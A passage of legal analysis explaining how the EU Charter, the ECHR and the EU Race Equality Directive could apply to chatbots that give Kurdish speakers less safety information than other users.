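European law mentions language more directly, but mainly in texts that bind public bodies. Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination based on language, among other grounds. It binds EU institutions, and national governments when they apply EU law. Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights also lists language, but it binds states and applies only in connection with another Convention right. These texts could therefore cover a ministry's chatbot, but usually not a private company's.

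The EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000 binds private companies that offer services to the public. It covers racial and ethnic origin but doesn't list language. It also prohibits indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral practice puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage without an objective justification. The directive doesn't require intent, so it covers the kind of unintended harm that US agencies have removed from their Title VI rules. Kurdish speakers, for example, could argue that a company discriminates against them if its chatbot leaves out safety information only in Kurdish. The company might reply that a language is not an ethnic group, or that the shortage of Kurdish text justifies the gap. The directive doesn't settle either point.
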